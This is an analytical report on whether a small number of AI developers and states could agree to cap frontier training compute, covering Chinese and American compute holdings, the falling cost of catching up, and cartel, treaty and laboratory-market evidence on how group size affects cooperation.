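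The Carnegie Endowment says that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems mistaken for a run inside a single data center, because the chips in Malaysia exchange data with each other and only the engineers are far away. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

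#### Who has it

These totals are hard to divide among companies. The table gives what is known about six of them. Each figure covers only part of the company's compute, and each B200 counts as 2.5 H100e.

| Company | Known compute | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 81,000 H100e at its Horinger site | Owner, and China's largest AI chip maker |
| Alibaba | 32,000 H100e at its Zhangbei site, among others | Owner, tenant, landlord and chip maker |
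| ByteDance | 36,000 B200s planned in Malaysia (90,000 H100e) | Owner, tenant and landlord |
| Tencent | 15,000 B200s in Japan (37,500 H100e) | Tenant, at least for these |
| Baidu | Has sold about 200,000 of its own chips (25,800 H100e) | Chip maker |
| DeepSeek | No reliable total; was hiring for a data center in Inner Mongolia | Developer |

The ByteDance figure comes from w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), which repeats a *Wall Street Journal* report. Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, would buy the chips and ByteDance would use them. At the time, Aolani said it was operating about $100 million worth of hardware, so the plan would be a very large expansion.

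More recent estimates are higher. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100e of compute in 2026 and expects 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. US-designed chips would provide about 65% of the 2027 total. Rented compute would rise from 1 million to 2.8 million H100e. If this forecast is right, most of the growth in Chinese compute would depend on firms and governments that could refuse to supply it.

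### The largest known Chinese sites

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest known AI data centers in China. Epoch based its estimate on the site's cooling equipment, as it usually does, and checked it against the electrical substation and backup generators, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The three buildings in operation hold an estimated 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. The table compares Horinger and an Alibaba site with the two leading American sites.

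| Site | Chips | Compute (H100e) | Power (MW) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | 169 | 190 |
| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend | 81,000 | 170 | 480 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | Amazon Trainium2 | 818,000 | 1,037 | 790 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | Nvidia | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 1,180 |

The figures for Zhangbei and Horinger come from Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* and *Huawei Horinger*, respectively. In early November 2026, Epoch put Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2. Epoch has since raised its figure for Colossus 2, which lowers Horinger's share to about 5.5%. Alibaba must have at least one larger site than Zhangbei, since Epoch lists it among the owners above 100,000 H100e. There may well be others. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds because so little about them is public.

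The last column shows that Chinese developers lack good chips much more than they lack electricity. Zhangbei and Horinger draw almost the same power, but Horinger does two and a half times as much arithmetic, and Colossus 2 does six times as much per megawatt as Zhangbei. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), a Hungarian newspaper article that draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that China has 24 gigawatts of working data center capacity of all kinds, against 56 in the United States. China has another 50 gigawatts under construction or announced. Data centers there typically take 12 to 18 months to build, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States. Power in Ulanqab, a city with 89 data centers built or planned, costs less than half the industrial rate in Beijing.

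So China could probably fill new sites quickly if it had the chips. This affects estimates of compute based on building size, because the same building could hold several times more compute if the chip supply changed.

### Strong models from smaller clusters

Chinese models are much closer to the American ones than these sites suggest. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the frontier by about four months in 2026, and many of them were Chinese. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, but that leading Chinese models lag by only about 6.5 months.

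The explanation for the difference relayed in *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) is that a 16-fold compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, but *distillation* lets the trailing side make up roughly half of that lead. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which can copy abilities that the stronger model's developer had to discover through expensive training and experiments.

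The 13 months are easy to reproduce roughly. Training compute at the frontier has grown 4- to 5-fold a year, and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability about every eight months, which amounts to a factor of 2.8 a year. (Both rates appear in EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, a wiki that cites Epoch AI for the second.) Together they make the leader's effective compute grow almost 13-fold a year. A developer with the same algorithms but a sixteenth of the compute is therefore where the leader used to be:

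lag = log 16 / log (4.5 × 2.8) ≈ 1.1 years, or 13 months

At the same pace, a 6.5-month lag corresponds to having a quarter of the compute. Whatever closes the rest of the gap helps Chinese developers about as much as quadrupling their present training compute would.

Distillation probably accounts for some of this, but how much is hard to establish. Comparing the expected lag with the observed one shows how much compute fails to explain, but that remainder could also include Chinese advances in algorithms and models tuned to do well on the tests used for the comparison. Some evidence suggests that common tests overstate the abilities of Chinese models. A joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, well below the newest American models in hacking ability. American critics accuse Moonshot of distilling American models and training on restricted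 chips in third countries such as Thailand. The Chinese embassy calls the accusations entirely unfounded.

The explanation matters for an agreement because distillation works only while there is a stronger model to copy. If American developers stopped, Chinese developers who relied on distillation could catch up quite cheaply, but would then have to pay for further progress themselves. Developers with better algorithms of their own could keep improving their models.

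A count of firms with very large clusters leaves out most of the notable Chinese AI developers. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers six of them: Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. Only Alibaba owns a site above 100,000 H100e. The four start-ups can rent from Alibaba and ByteDance, much as OpenAI rents from Microsoft, and MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot were all hiring people to build or run their own data centers. Wu and colleagues think that the six often run models on Chinese chips but rarely use them for the main training of large models.

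Meituan, a food delivery company, has built a language model with 560 billion weights. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's later claim to have trained a model with a trillion weights on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. If the claim is true, Chinese chips are more useful for training than the failure of DeepSeek's R2 run suggested, and a company few people would have considered an AI developer can train very large models.

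A cap on training that covered the nearest Chinese developers would need at least these six firms. Tencent, Baidu and Meituan would bring the number to nine, and Huawei would make ten if the agreement also covered owners. With the eight American firms, the agreement would have between 14 and 18 parties, which is no longer a very small group.

### Counting states

An agreement would have far fewer parties if each government signed for its own companies. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI, which uses customs records and estimates of Chinese production. The ownership figure for Chinese companies is lower, at just over 5%, and the gap is about the size of the smuggled stock. The remaining 18% is in other countries. The effective number of states is therefore between 1.8 and 1.9, depending on how that 18%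 is divided among the other countries, compared with 4.5 for the five American developers.

The two countries' share of training is even larger. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the estimated training compute of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, and the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The effective number is below two because the United States dominates, but an agreement would still need China. China has a tenth of the world's compute and its models are six months behind, so it could overtake the United States if the United States stopped alone.

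Counting compute by location gives a different result from counting it by owner. Malaysia was on track to become the third-largest country for data centers by 2026, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, which also names India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as states whose AI ambitions depended on access to compute. American hyperscalers are investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies expanding in the same three countries.

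ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia shows that several states can have some claim to the same chips. An American company designed them, a Southeast Asian company would own them, and a Chinese company would use them. The United States could stop further deliveries and China could give orders to ByteDance, but only Malaysia could send police or inspectors into the building. An agreement between the United States and China could cover the cluster, but verifying compliance would require Malaysia's cooperation.

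Countries that host data centers could also become developers. A state with working data centers full of modern chips has already done the slowest part of becoming one, and it could require the foreign owners to reserve some capacity for a national project. It would still need researchers, and it would risk losing its chip supply and its foreign customers, so most hosts have good reason not to try.

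Researchers at Oxford have proposed that middle powers, meaning wealthy states other than the United States and China, build advanced AI together. If their project reached the frontier, it would add a new party to deal with. Dealing with it might be easier than dealing with several national projects, since a single body would represent all its members. But governments that had just spent billions to escape dependence on American and Chinese companies would probably not want to join a cap that kept them behind both.

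### What it would cost to catch up

An entrant needs enough compute to train a model as capable as the ones that worry the parties to an agreement. The cost of doing this falls over time. Chip performance per dollar rises by about 37% a year, according to Epoch AI figures relayed by Tech Jacks Solutions. Better algorithms and data also reduce the FLOP needed to reach a fixed level of ability.

The table assumes that a model needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train today, about 25 times as much as GPT-4, and that this requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year. An H100e running at half of its 10^15 FLOP per second does about 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so the number of chips is the training requirement divided by that figure. The price in the first row is based on Colossus, whose hardware cost about $35,000 per chip, and the later rows allow for cheaper computation.

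| Years from now | FLOP needed | H100e for a 100-day run | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 116,000 | $4.1 billion |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 39,000 | $990 million |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 13,000 | $240 million |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 4,300 | $58 million |

By the third year, the run is slightly smaller than GPT-4's and the hardware costs about one seventieth of the original price. Today, only about eight or nine companies own a single site with enough chips for the first row. After three years, every company in the table of Chinese holdings could probably afford the run, as could most governments and many firms that have never trained a large model. At the end of 2025, the chips outside the five hyperscalers came to about 5.8 million H100e, enough for more than 1,300 clusters of 4,300. Most of those chips are busy with other work, so far fewer organisations could do the run, but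 there would probably be at least several dozen and could be hundreds. A smuggler might also be able to supply a cluster of that size, since a broker in Epoch's list of alleged cases, who calls himself Mike, handled 4,800 chips.

This result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. The eight-month halving time has a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. After three years, the run would need about 800 H100e if the halving time were 5 months and about 19,500 if it were 14 months. A cluster of 19,500 H100e would cost around $270 million, which would still be too expensive for many organisations.

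The table also understates the cost of entry. An entrant has to know the better algorithms, and leading developers no longer publish many of theirs. It also has to hire people who can run thousands of chips for months. It needs compute for experiments too, which took up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so the final run may be only a modest part of the total cost. Open-weight models reduce some of these costs, because a newcomer can download one and continue training it instead of starting from scratch.

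#### Joining several sites together

An entrant without a large site could try to train across several smaller ones. The Horinger and Zhangbei sites together have about 113,000 H100e, nearly enough for the run in the first row, although they belong to different companies and use different chips.

*China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, by the data center contractor Introl, describes a Chinese network that links 40 cities and supposedly reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data center. No independent test supports this, and a result for one kind of workload might not hold for training a frontier model, in which thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. Until a developer does its largest runs this way, multi-site training is more useful to a state with several large campuses than to a newcomer with many tiny ones.

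#### Huawei's production

The number of Chinese developers that could join the frontier depends heavily on how many chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Those chips would amount to 880,000 H100e, enough for seven clusters of the size in the first row of the table, but less than 4% of the 23 million H100e that Epoch expects from Nvidia.

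The shortage is mostly of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies a year if they made nothing else. But Chinese memory makers are only beginning to produce HBM. Huawei has relied on smuggled memory and on a stockpile of foreign memory that should run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of its chips for 2026 contain Chinese HBM, and half of that year's output uses slower memory instead of HBM.

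If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, it would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. If smugglers supplied ten times as much HBM as Chinese producers, which Epoch considers implausible, Huawei's output would rise to about 11% of Nvidia's. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei's chips would also remain three to four years behind Nvidia's in speed. In September 2026, Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company could not even meet Chinese demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

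Imports could change this far more quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a case in which the United States allows China to buy three million H200s in 2026. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the sale would roughly double China's total compute as ChinaTalk estimates it, and would provide more than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. In January 2026, the United States began considering applications to sell H200s to China, reportedly with a limit of 75,000 per customer. That would still be enough for each approved buyer to build a cluster almost as large as Horinger. The number of Chinese firms that can train large models over the next few years therefore depends partly on which sales American officials license.

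### The rising cost of the frontier

The compute needed to join the frontier keeps rising. The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would grow about 35-fold in three years. If training runs grew as quickly as the largest sites, a frontier run in three years would need about 4.1 million H100e. Even with cheaper chips, the hardware would cost about $56 billion, nearly a thousand times the $58 million it would take to match today's run.

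This trend may not last. The total compute of AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, doubling about every nine months according to Epoch AI, and the largest sites can't outgrow the whole industry forever. But even at the slower rate, a frontier run in three years would use 16 times as many H100e as today's, and its hardware would cost about six times as much after allowing for cheaper chips.

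Chinese firms are unlikely to keep up with this pace on their own chips. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, and Huawei's campus at Wuhu to reach about 151,000 in December 2027. If the largest site's compute keeps doubling every seven months from the present size of Colossus 2, it will reach about 6.5 million H100e by early 2028, and Horinger will have fallen from 5.5% of the largest site to about 2%. Heffernan reports that Goldman Sachs projected the five American hyperscalers would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance.

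Few organisations will be able to join the leaders at the frontier, and that number may even shrink, but many will be able to reach the level the leaders have today. An agreement meant only to keep the leaders from racing ahead can focus on the first group. The second group grows every year with or without an agreement, and it matters more if today's models or the next ones are dangerous in the wrong hands.

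A pause would let other developers catch up with the leaders. As long as the leaders keep building, the rising cost of the frontier keeps most others away from it. Once they stop, the cost of matching their models falls, perhaps 70-fold in three years. A fixed cap on training FLOP slows this somewhat, because the leaders can still improve their algorithms under it and stay ahead of newcomers. If only chips became cheaper, training at a cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would still take $1.6 billion of hardware after three years. But many governments and large companies could afford that, including some unlikely to be invited to the first negotiations. The longer the pause lasted, the more of them the original signatories would have to persuade to join.

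## Why agreement is easier among fewer parties

Each added signatory makes a compute agreement harder to negotiate and harder to keep. Most of the theory behind this comes from the study of cartels, groups of rival firms that agree to sell less so that they can charge more. Like a cartel's members, developers under a compute limit would be tempted to break the agreement while the others kept to it.

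### Goods that only a group can provide

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson asked when the members of a group will pay for something that benefits all of them, including those who pay nothing. One member will pay for it alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. If C is the cost, V is the benefit to the whole group and F is the member's share of that benefit, the condition is:

F > C / V

When five equal members share a good, each gets a fifth of the benefit, so any one of them would pay for it alone if it cost less than a fifth of what the group gains. In a group of a thousand, it would have to cost less than a thousandth. Even a small group usually gets less of the good than would be best for it, because the member who pays stops when more is no longer worth the price to that member alone. The largest member also tends to carry most of the cost, which Olson called the exploitation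 of the great by the small.

In groups of intermediate size, no member gains enough to provide the shared benefit alone, but everyone notices if one stops contributing. Olson thought theory could not predict whether such groups would organise and succeed. The five leading AI developers are in this position. None can bring about a general slowdown alone, but each is large enough for the rest to notice if it drops out of an agreement.

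Olson also distinguished groups that welcome new members from groups that don't. An association lobbying for lower taxes welcomes every recruit, since one member's tax cut doesn't reduce anyone else's. But when firms agree to keep a price high, a firm that stays out can sell more at that price, taking those sales from the others. Such an agreement needs nearly every firm in the market, so any of them can threaten to stay out unless it gets better terms.

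If a compute limit makes a disaster less likely, everyone benefits, including developers that refused to sign. But those developers could also take customers and technical leadership from the signatories while the signatories held back, so the limit has to cover every serious competitor. Having few competitors helps mainly because fewer of them could hold out.

### More parties, more ways to fail

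Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, applies similar reasoning to states, which have no government above them to enforce their promises. He describes three ways that having more states involved makes cooperation harder.

One reason agreement is easier among fewer parties is that it is easier to find terms that suit them all. Two governments had to find a way out of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Many more were involved in the crisis of 1914, and it was much harder even to establish whose interests mattered and what they were. Among n parties there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each of which may have its own dispute to settle. Two parties make 1 pair, five make 10, the eight American firms that own or use most frontier compute make 28, and a group of 18 that included the Chinese developers would make 153. A single meeting can settle many disputes, so the work need not grow quite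 this fast. But several of the eight firms also rent compute to one another or invest in one another, and a limit would disturb those contracts too.

A larger group is also more likely to include an unreliable member. Oye mentions states that care little about the future, that are too weak at home to carry out their own policy, or that cannot tell whether others are cheating. If each party has an independent 5% chance of breaking the agreement in any year, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 10% with two parties, 23% with five and 60% with 18.

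Punishing violations is also harder in a large group. When two parties deal with each other repeatedly, each can answer a violation in kind, which hurts the violator, but in a larger group the same response hurts everyone. If OpenAI broke a cap on training and Anthropic retaliated by training a larger model, Google would suffer although it had done nothing wrong, and it would have a reason to abandon the cap too.

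Oye points out that reducing the number of parties by leaving some out usually reduces what the agreement can achieve. Two countries can still open their markets to each other while keeping them closed to the rest, but a single supplier outside an embargo on military technology may be enough to defeat it. A compute agreement is more like the embargo. Oye's explanation gives equal weight to the number of parties, how far their interests overlap, and whether they expect to keep dealing with one another. *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, an essay by Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane that closes the same collection, adds that perceptions are often decisive.

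### Telling cheating from chance

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treats holding a cartel together as an information problem. A firm that can secretly undercut the agreed price earns more than one that charges it, so the members have to find out who is cheating. They can rarely see each other's prices, but they can see which firms are gaining customers. But customers also switch firms for ordinary reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares detecting cheating to playing a game with a die that may be unfair. A player who loses 20 rounds of 50, when chance would give about 15, may just be unlucky, but one who loses 400 of 1,000 should probably leave the game.

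Stigler calculated how many customers a cheating firm could win before its rivals became suspicious. In one version, there are 100 buyers, each with a 90% chance of returning to its usual seller. With two sellers, the cheater can raise its sales by about 4% undetected. With five sellers, it can take about 5.6% from each of its four rivals, or 22% in all. With ten, the total is close to 50%. The amount it can take from each rival hardly changes, so its total gain grows with the number of rivals. If the other nine compare their records, the total falls to less than 30%.

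Developers would have much less of this kind of evidence. They do only a few very large training runs a year, and a secret run takes no customers from competitors until the developer releases the model. Waiting for suspicious results would therefore be a poor way to enforce a limit on training. Stigler considered it more efficient to give each firm a fixed share of the market and inspect its output, as legal cartels commonly did. Capping each developer's compute and having inspectors count the chips would be similar. How much developers could cheat would then depend much more on the quality of the inspections than on the number of signatories.

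Leaks are another source of information. If each of n people has an independent chance p of revealing a secret, the chance that it comes out is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Stigler applied this to secret discounts. If each customer who receives one has a 1% chance of revealing it to a rival seller, a discount to 100 customers has a 63% chance of reaching a rival. A hidden training run could easily need more than 100 staff and suppliers. But they would probably be more discreet than customers, who gain by telling other sellers about a discount. Their chances of talking would also not be independent if they all worked for the same firm.

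Stigler also expected firms to collude more successfully when they can identify one policy that is best for all of them. He thought they could do this when lobbying for a favourable law, but mostly couldn't when choosing directions of research. A cap in FLOP gives the parties a number to agree on. Scher and colleagues would add restrictions on algorithmic research to their cap, and these are much closer to the research decisions that Stigler thought firms fail to agree about.

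### The repeated game

Economists usually study the durability of such agreements with a repeated game. Suppose n identical firms sell the same product, and in every round each decides how much to produce. The more they produce in total, the lower the price. Let A be the difference between the price at which nobody would buy and the cost of making one unit. A firm's profit in a round is then:

profit = own output × (A − total output)

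Three profits matter. If the firms limit their total output to A/2, which gives the highest joint profit, and share it equally, each earns:

K = A² / 4n

If one firm breaks the limit while the others keep it, its best choice is to produce A(n + 1)/4n. This is more than its quota but not so much that it ruins the price, and for that round it earns:

B = A²(n + 1)² / 16n²

The other firms then give up on the agreement. Every firm produces whatever suits it best given what the rest produce, namely A/(n + 1), and from then on each earns:

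P = A² / (n + 1)²

Let δ be the weight that a firm gives to profit one round ahead, compared with the same profit now. At δ = 0.9, for example, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents today. Keeping the agreement forever is worth K/(1 − δ), while breaking it is worth B now and P in every later round. The agreement holds if:

K / (1 − δ) ≥ B + δP / (1 − δ)

Solving for δ gives:

δ ≥ (B − K) / (B − P) = (n + 1)² / ((n + 1)² + 4n)

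The table sets A at 80, the value Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021) used in the laboratory version of this game reported in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*. Changing A changes the profits but not the minimum weight.

| Firms | Profit from keeping the limit (K) | Profit in the round of breaking it (B) | Profit per round afterwards (P) | Minimum weight on the next round |
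|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 900 | 711 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 320 | 576 | 178 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 160 | 484 | 53 | 0.75 |
| 18 | 89 | 446 | 18 | 0.83 |

A firm that breaks the limit earns only an eighth more in that round if there are two firms, because it already had half the market, but it triples its profit if there are ten. A breakdown also costs firms more in a larger group, which gives them more reason to keep to the limit, but the gain from breaking it grows faster.

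None of these weights is very demanding if a round is short, so the number of parties hardly matters for firms with a secure future. A firm that discounts the future at 10% a year would keep the limit in a group of two as long as the others needed less than 6.7 years to discover a violation and respond. The figure is 4.6 years in a group of five and 3 years in a group of ten.

Group size matters more if the firms doubt that the game will last. Suppose there is an even chance each year that it ends, perhaps because one developer gains an irreversible lead. The others would then have to discover a violation and respond within about 10 months in a group of two, 7 months in a group of five and 4 months in a group of ten. A large training run takes about 100 days, so a group of ten would have only a few weeks to respond if it discovered a violation at the end of the run.

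### What carries over to compute

Competition over compute closely resembles this game in some ways. Developers compete largely on quantity, by choosing how many chips to buy or rent and how large a model to train. They make these choices repeatedly, and each developer's choice affects the others' prospects. They also face the same basic temptation, because a developer gains most from extra compute when its rivals have agreed not to use theirs.

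The benefit of restraint is much less similar between a cartel and a compute limit. A cartel's members receive a higher price almost at once, and they can measure it. Developers under a compute limit would save money on chips, but the main purpose would be to reduce a danger whose size they dispute. A developer that thinks the danger is small sees little difference between keeping the limit and letting it collapse. In the formula, its K is close to its P, and as K approaches P, the minimum weight rises toward 1, whatever the number of firms.

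The game also assumes that payoffs stay the same from round to round. Oye calls this condition quite restrictive and gives surprise attack as a case where it fails, since an attack changes what the victim can do afterwards. A breakthrough in AI might be another such case. The game also has a fixed set of players, but the group a compute agreement has to cover would probably grow for as long as a pause lasted.

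Finally, the other firms have to carry out their threat. After a violation, they would all earn more by forgiving the cheater and restoring the limit than by competing forever. A cheater who expects to be forgiven may not fear punishment much.

### Treaties that no court can enforce

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, uses two models to study this last difficulty for treaties between states. One is a repeated game in which countries can use only punishments that they would not want to renegotiate when the time came. In the other, countries decide whether to sign, and the number of signatories, the treaty's terms and the behaviour of non-signatories all depend on one another. In both, a treaty achieves little when many countries share the resource it protects.

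A simple model of a pollution treaty shows why. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, describes the usual approach, in which signatories choose what is best for them jointly and each outsider chooses what is best for itself. Suppose there are five countries. Each unit of pollution that any of them removes is worth 1 to every country, and removing q units costs a country q²/2. An outsider removes 1 unit, because it counts only its own benefit. Each signatory to a treaty with k members removes k units, because it counts the benefit to all the members.

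| Members of the treaty | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 9.0 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 12.5 | n/a |

All five countries do best together, with 12.5 each. But if one leaves, the other four continue with a weaker treaty and the one that left gets 16.5. A member of the group of four also gains by leaving, since it gets 10.5 instead of 9. The incentive to leave ends only when the group is down to three, because a member that leaves then gets 6.5, the same as if it had stayed.

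In this example, the largest stable treaty has three members however many countries there are. Those three achieve 45% of the gain from full cooperation when there are five countries, but only about 0.1% when there are 100. Because there are few frontier developers, even a partial agreement would therefore cover much of the problem, an advantage that has little to do with bargaining.

The number three depends on the costs and benefits in the example, and other assumptions allow larger treaties. If all five countries believed that one departure would end the treaty, each would compare 12.5 from staying with 4.5 from leaving, and stay. That threat is weak because the remaining four would get 9 each by continuing without the fifth. The threat may be more believable for a compute limit. An outsider to a pollution treaty merely enjoys the cleaner air, while a developer outside a compute limit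 could overtake the signatories, who would then have good reason to abandon the limit.

### Laboratory markets

Economists have tested how the number of firms affects collusion by paying volunteers to act as firms. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms under the same rules. As in the game above, each player chose a quantity. There was some collusion with two firms. With three, output was usually at the level that theory predicts when each firm pursues only its own profit. Markets with four or five firms never colluded, and their output was typically at or above that level.

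Oechssler, Roomets and Roth tested whether four firms would learn to trust each other if given more time, using markets that ran for 1,200 rounds. Markets with two firms gradually became collusive, but none with four did so permanently, and average output in the four-firm markets always stayed above the competitive prediction.

By this evidence, five developers are already too many. The two governments that matter most are in a better position, if each can speak for its own companies. But the experiments may understate how well five developers could cooperate, because the players usually couldn't talk or sign anything and had to find a common policy through their choices alone. A compute agreement would have written terms and probably inspectors.

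Hanaki and Masiliūnas also question whether the number of firms is what makes the difference. In the standard experiment, adding firms changes the profits as well, as the table for the repeated game shows. They measure the incentive by dividing what a firm gains from cooperation by what it gains from breaking it, which gives 0.89 for two firms and 0.64 for four. (One divided by one plus this index is the minimum weight, so the two figures correspond to 0.53 and 0.61.)

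They therefore adjusted the payoffs so that markets of two, three and four firms all had the same index (0.64), the same collusive output and the same competitive output. The experiment had 360 participants in 129 markets, each lasting 20 rounds. Under the standard payoffs, smaller markets were more collusive, as usual. Under the adjusted payoffs, the number of firms had no direct effect on average output or profit.

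An earlier experiment on contributions to a shared fund gave a similar result. People contributed less in groups of ten than in groups of four, but the difference disappeared when each person's return on a contribution was the same in both group sizes.

Having few parties does little to help an agreement on compute if each would gain a great deal by breaking it, and even a larger group could keep an agreement if cheating brought little benefit. Negotiators can't do much about the number of frontier developers, but they may be able to make cheating less rewarding, for example by making violations easier to detect or by arranging for chip suppliers to cut off a violator.

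### Real industries and cartels

Stigler looked for an effect of the number of sellers on prices and found it surprisingly small. In 53 American cities in 1939, newspaper advertising rates were about 5% above the average where there was one evening paper and 5% below it where there were two, after allowing for circulation. Among 345 radio stations in four Midwestern states, advertising rates were about 5% lower where a county had twice as many stations. Neither result shows whether the owners were colluding, since competition alone could produce such differences.

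He then compared profits across 17 industries in the 1950s. The more concentrated industries were generally more profitable, but he saw no relationship among those where the sum of squared market shares was below 0.25, which means an effective number of more than four firms. The five leading AI developers have an effective number of about 4.5, so by his rough threshold they are slightly too many for concentration to make agreement easier. This is weak evidence, because 17 industries are very few and high profits can have many causes besides collusion.

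Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed the research on real cartels in 2006 and found no simple relationship between the number of firms in an industry and the success of its cartel. One possible reason is that firms in the most concentrated industries can keep prices high without a formal agreement, so they never appear in the records as cartels. Some larger groups also compensated for their size with a trade association that collected information about the members.

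The cartels in these studies lasted about five years on average, but many collapsed within a year and others survived for decades. Cheating ended some, but new producers and the difficulty of adjusting the terms when conditions changed were bigger problems. Both would be severe for compute, where total capacity doubles in less than a year and the cost of matching today's models falls quickly. A group of five that had agreed on a cap would soon have to renegotiate it.

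### Five firms of unequal size

Terms are easier to agree on when the parties are alike, because an equal limit then affects them all equally. The five developers aren't alike. The table applies two possible limits to Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025: a flat cap of one million H100e on each developer's compute use, and a proportional cut that removes the same total, about 1.5 million H100e.

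| Developer | Compute before (H100e) | Given up under a flat cap | Given up under a proportional cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 743,000 (43%) | 431,000 (25%) |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 583,000 (37%) | 392,000 (25%) |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 190,000 (16%) | 294,000 (25%) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0 | 246,000 (25%) |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0 | 152,000 (25%) |

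OpenAI and Google would object to the flat cap because they would provide almost nine tenths of the reduction. The cap would impose what Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small. SpaceXAI would give up nothing and could add 385,000 H100e, which would bring it level with OpenAI.

The proportional cut would preserve OpenAI's relative lead in compute, so Meta and SpaceXAI would object. Anthropic would also do better under the flat cap, so three of the five would prefer it, but a majority isn't enough when any one company can make the agreement fail by staying out.

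SpaceXAI's objection to a proportional cut is stronger than it may look. In the repeated game with five firms and A at 80, a firm with a tenth of the total quota would earn 160 per round by keeping the limit, but 178 if there were no agreement and all five competed on equal terms. It would have no reason to sign, however much it cared about the future. A firm needs more than a ninth of the quota to gain from an agreement, and SpaceXAI had 10% of the five developers' compute. This assumes that SpaceXAI could expand as cheaply as the others. If it couldn't, it would expect to earn less from open competition and might accept a smaller share.

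Payments could narrow the gap. SpaceXAI might sell its unused allowance under the flat cap to OpenAI, which would then have to give up 358,000 H100e instead of 743,000. But the total reduction would shrink from 25% to 18%, because OpenAI would use the allowance that SpaceXAI had left unused. The parties could lower the cap to make up for this, but they would then have to negotiate the lower figure.

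Either rule also needs reliable figures. A proportional cut rewards developers for having a lot of compute on the baseline date, so each would want to buy chips before then or exaggerate what it had. A flat cap avoids this, but the parties still couldn't be sure how much each was giving up. Given the range of Epoch's estimate for OpenAI, a cap of one million could remove anywhere from 20% to 54% of OpenAI's compute.

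## Why a few close rivals may race instead

AI developers might gain much more from breaking an agreement than cartel members do, because the first to build a far stronger system could take a permanent lead. Researchers have published formal models of such a race since 2013. In most of them, fewer competitors mean less danger, but a race can occur with only two.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much of the later work builds on. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

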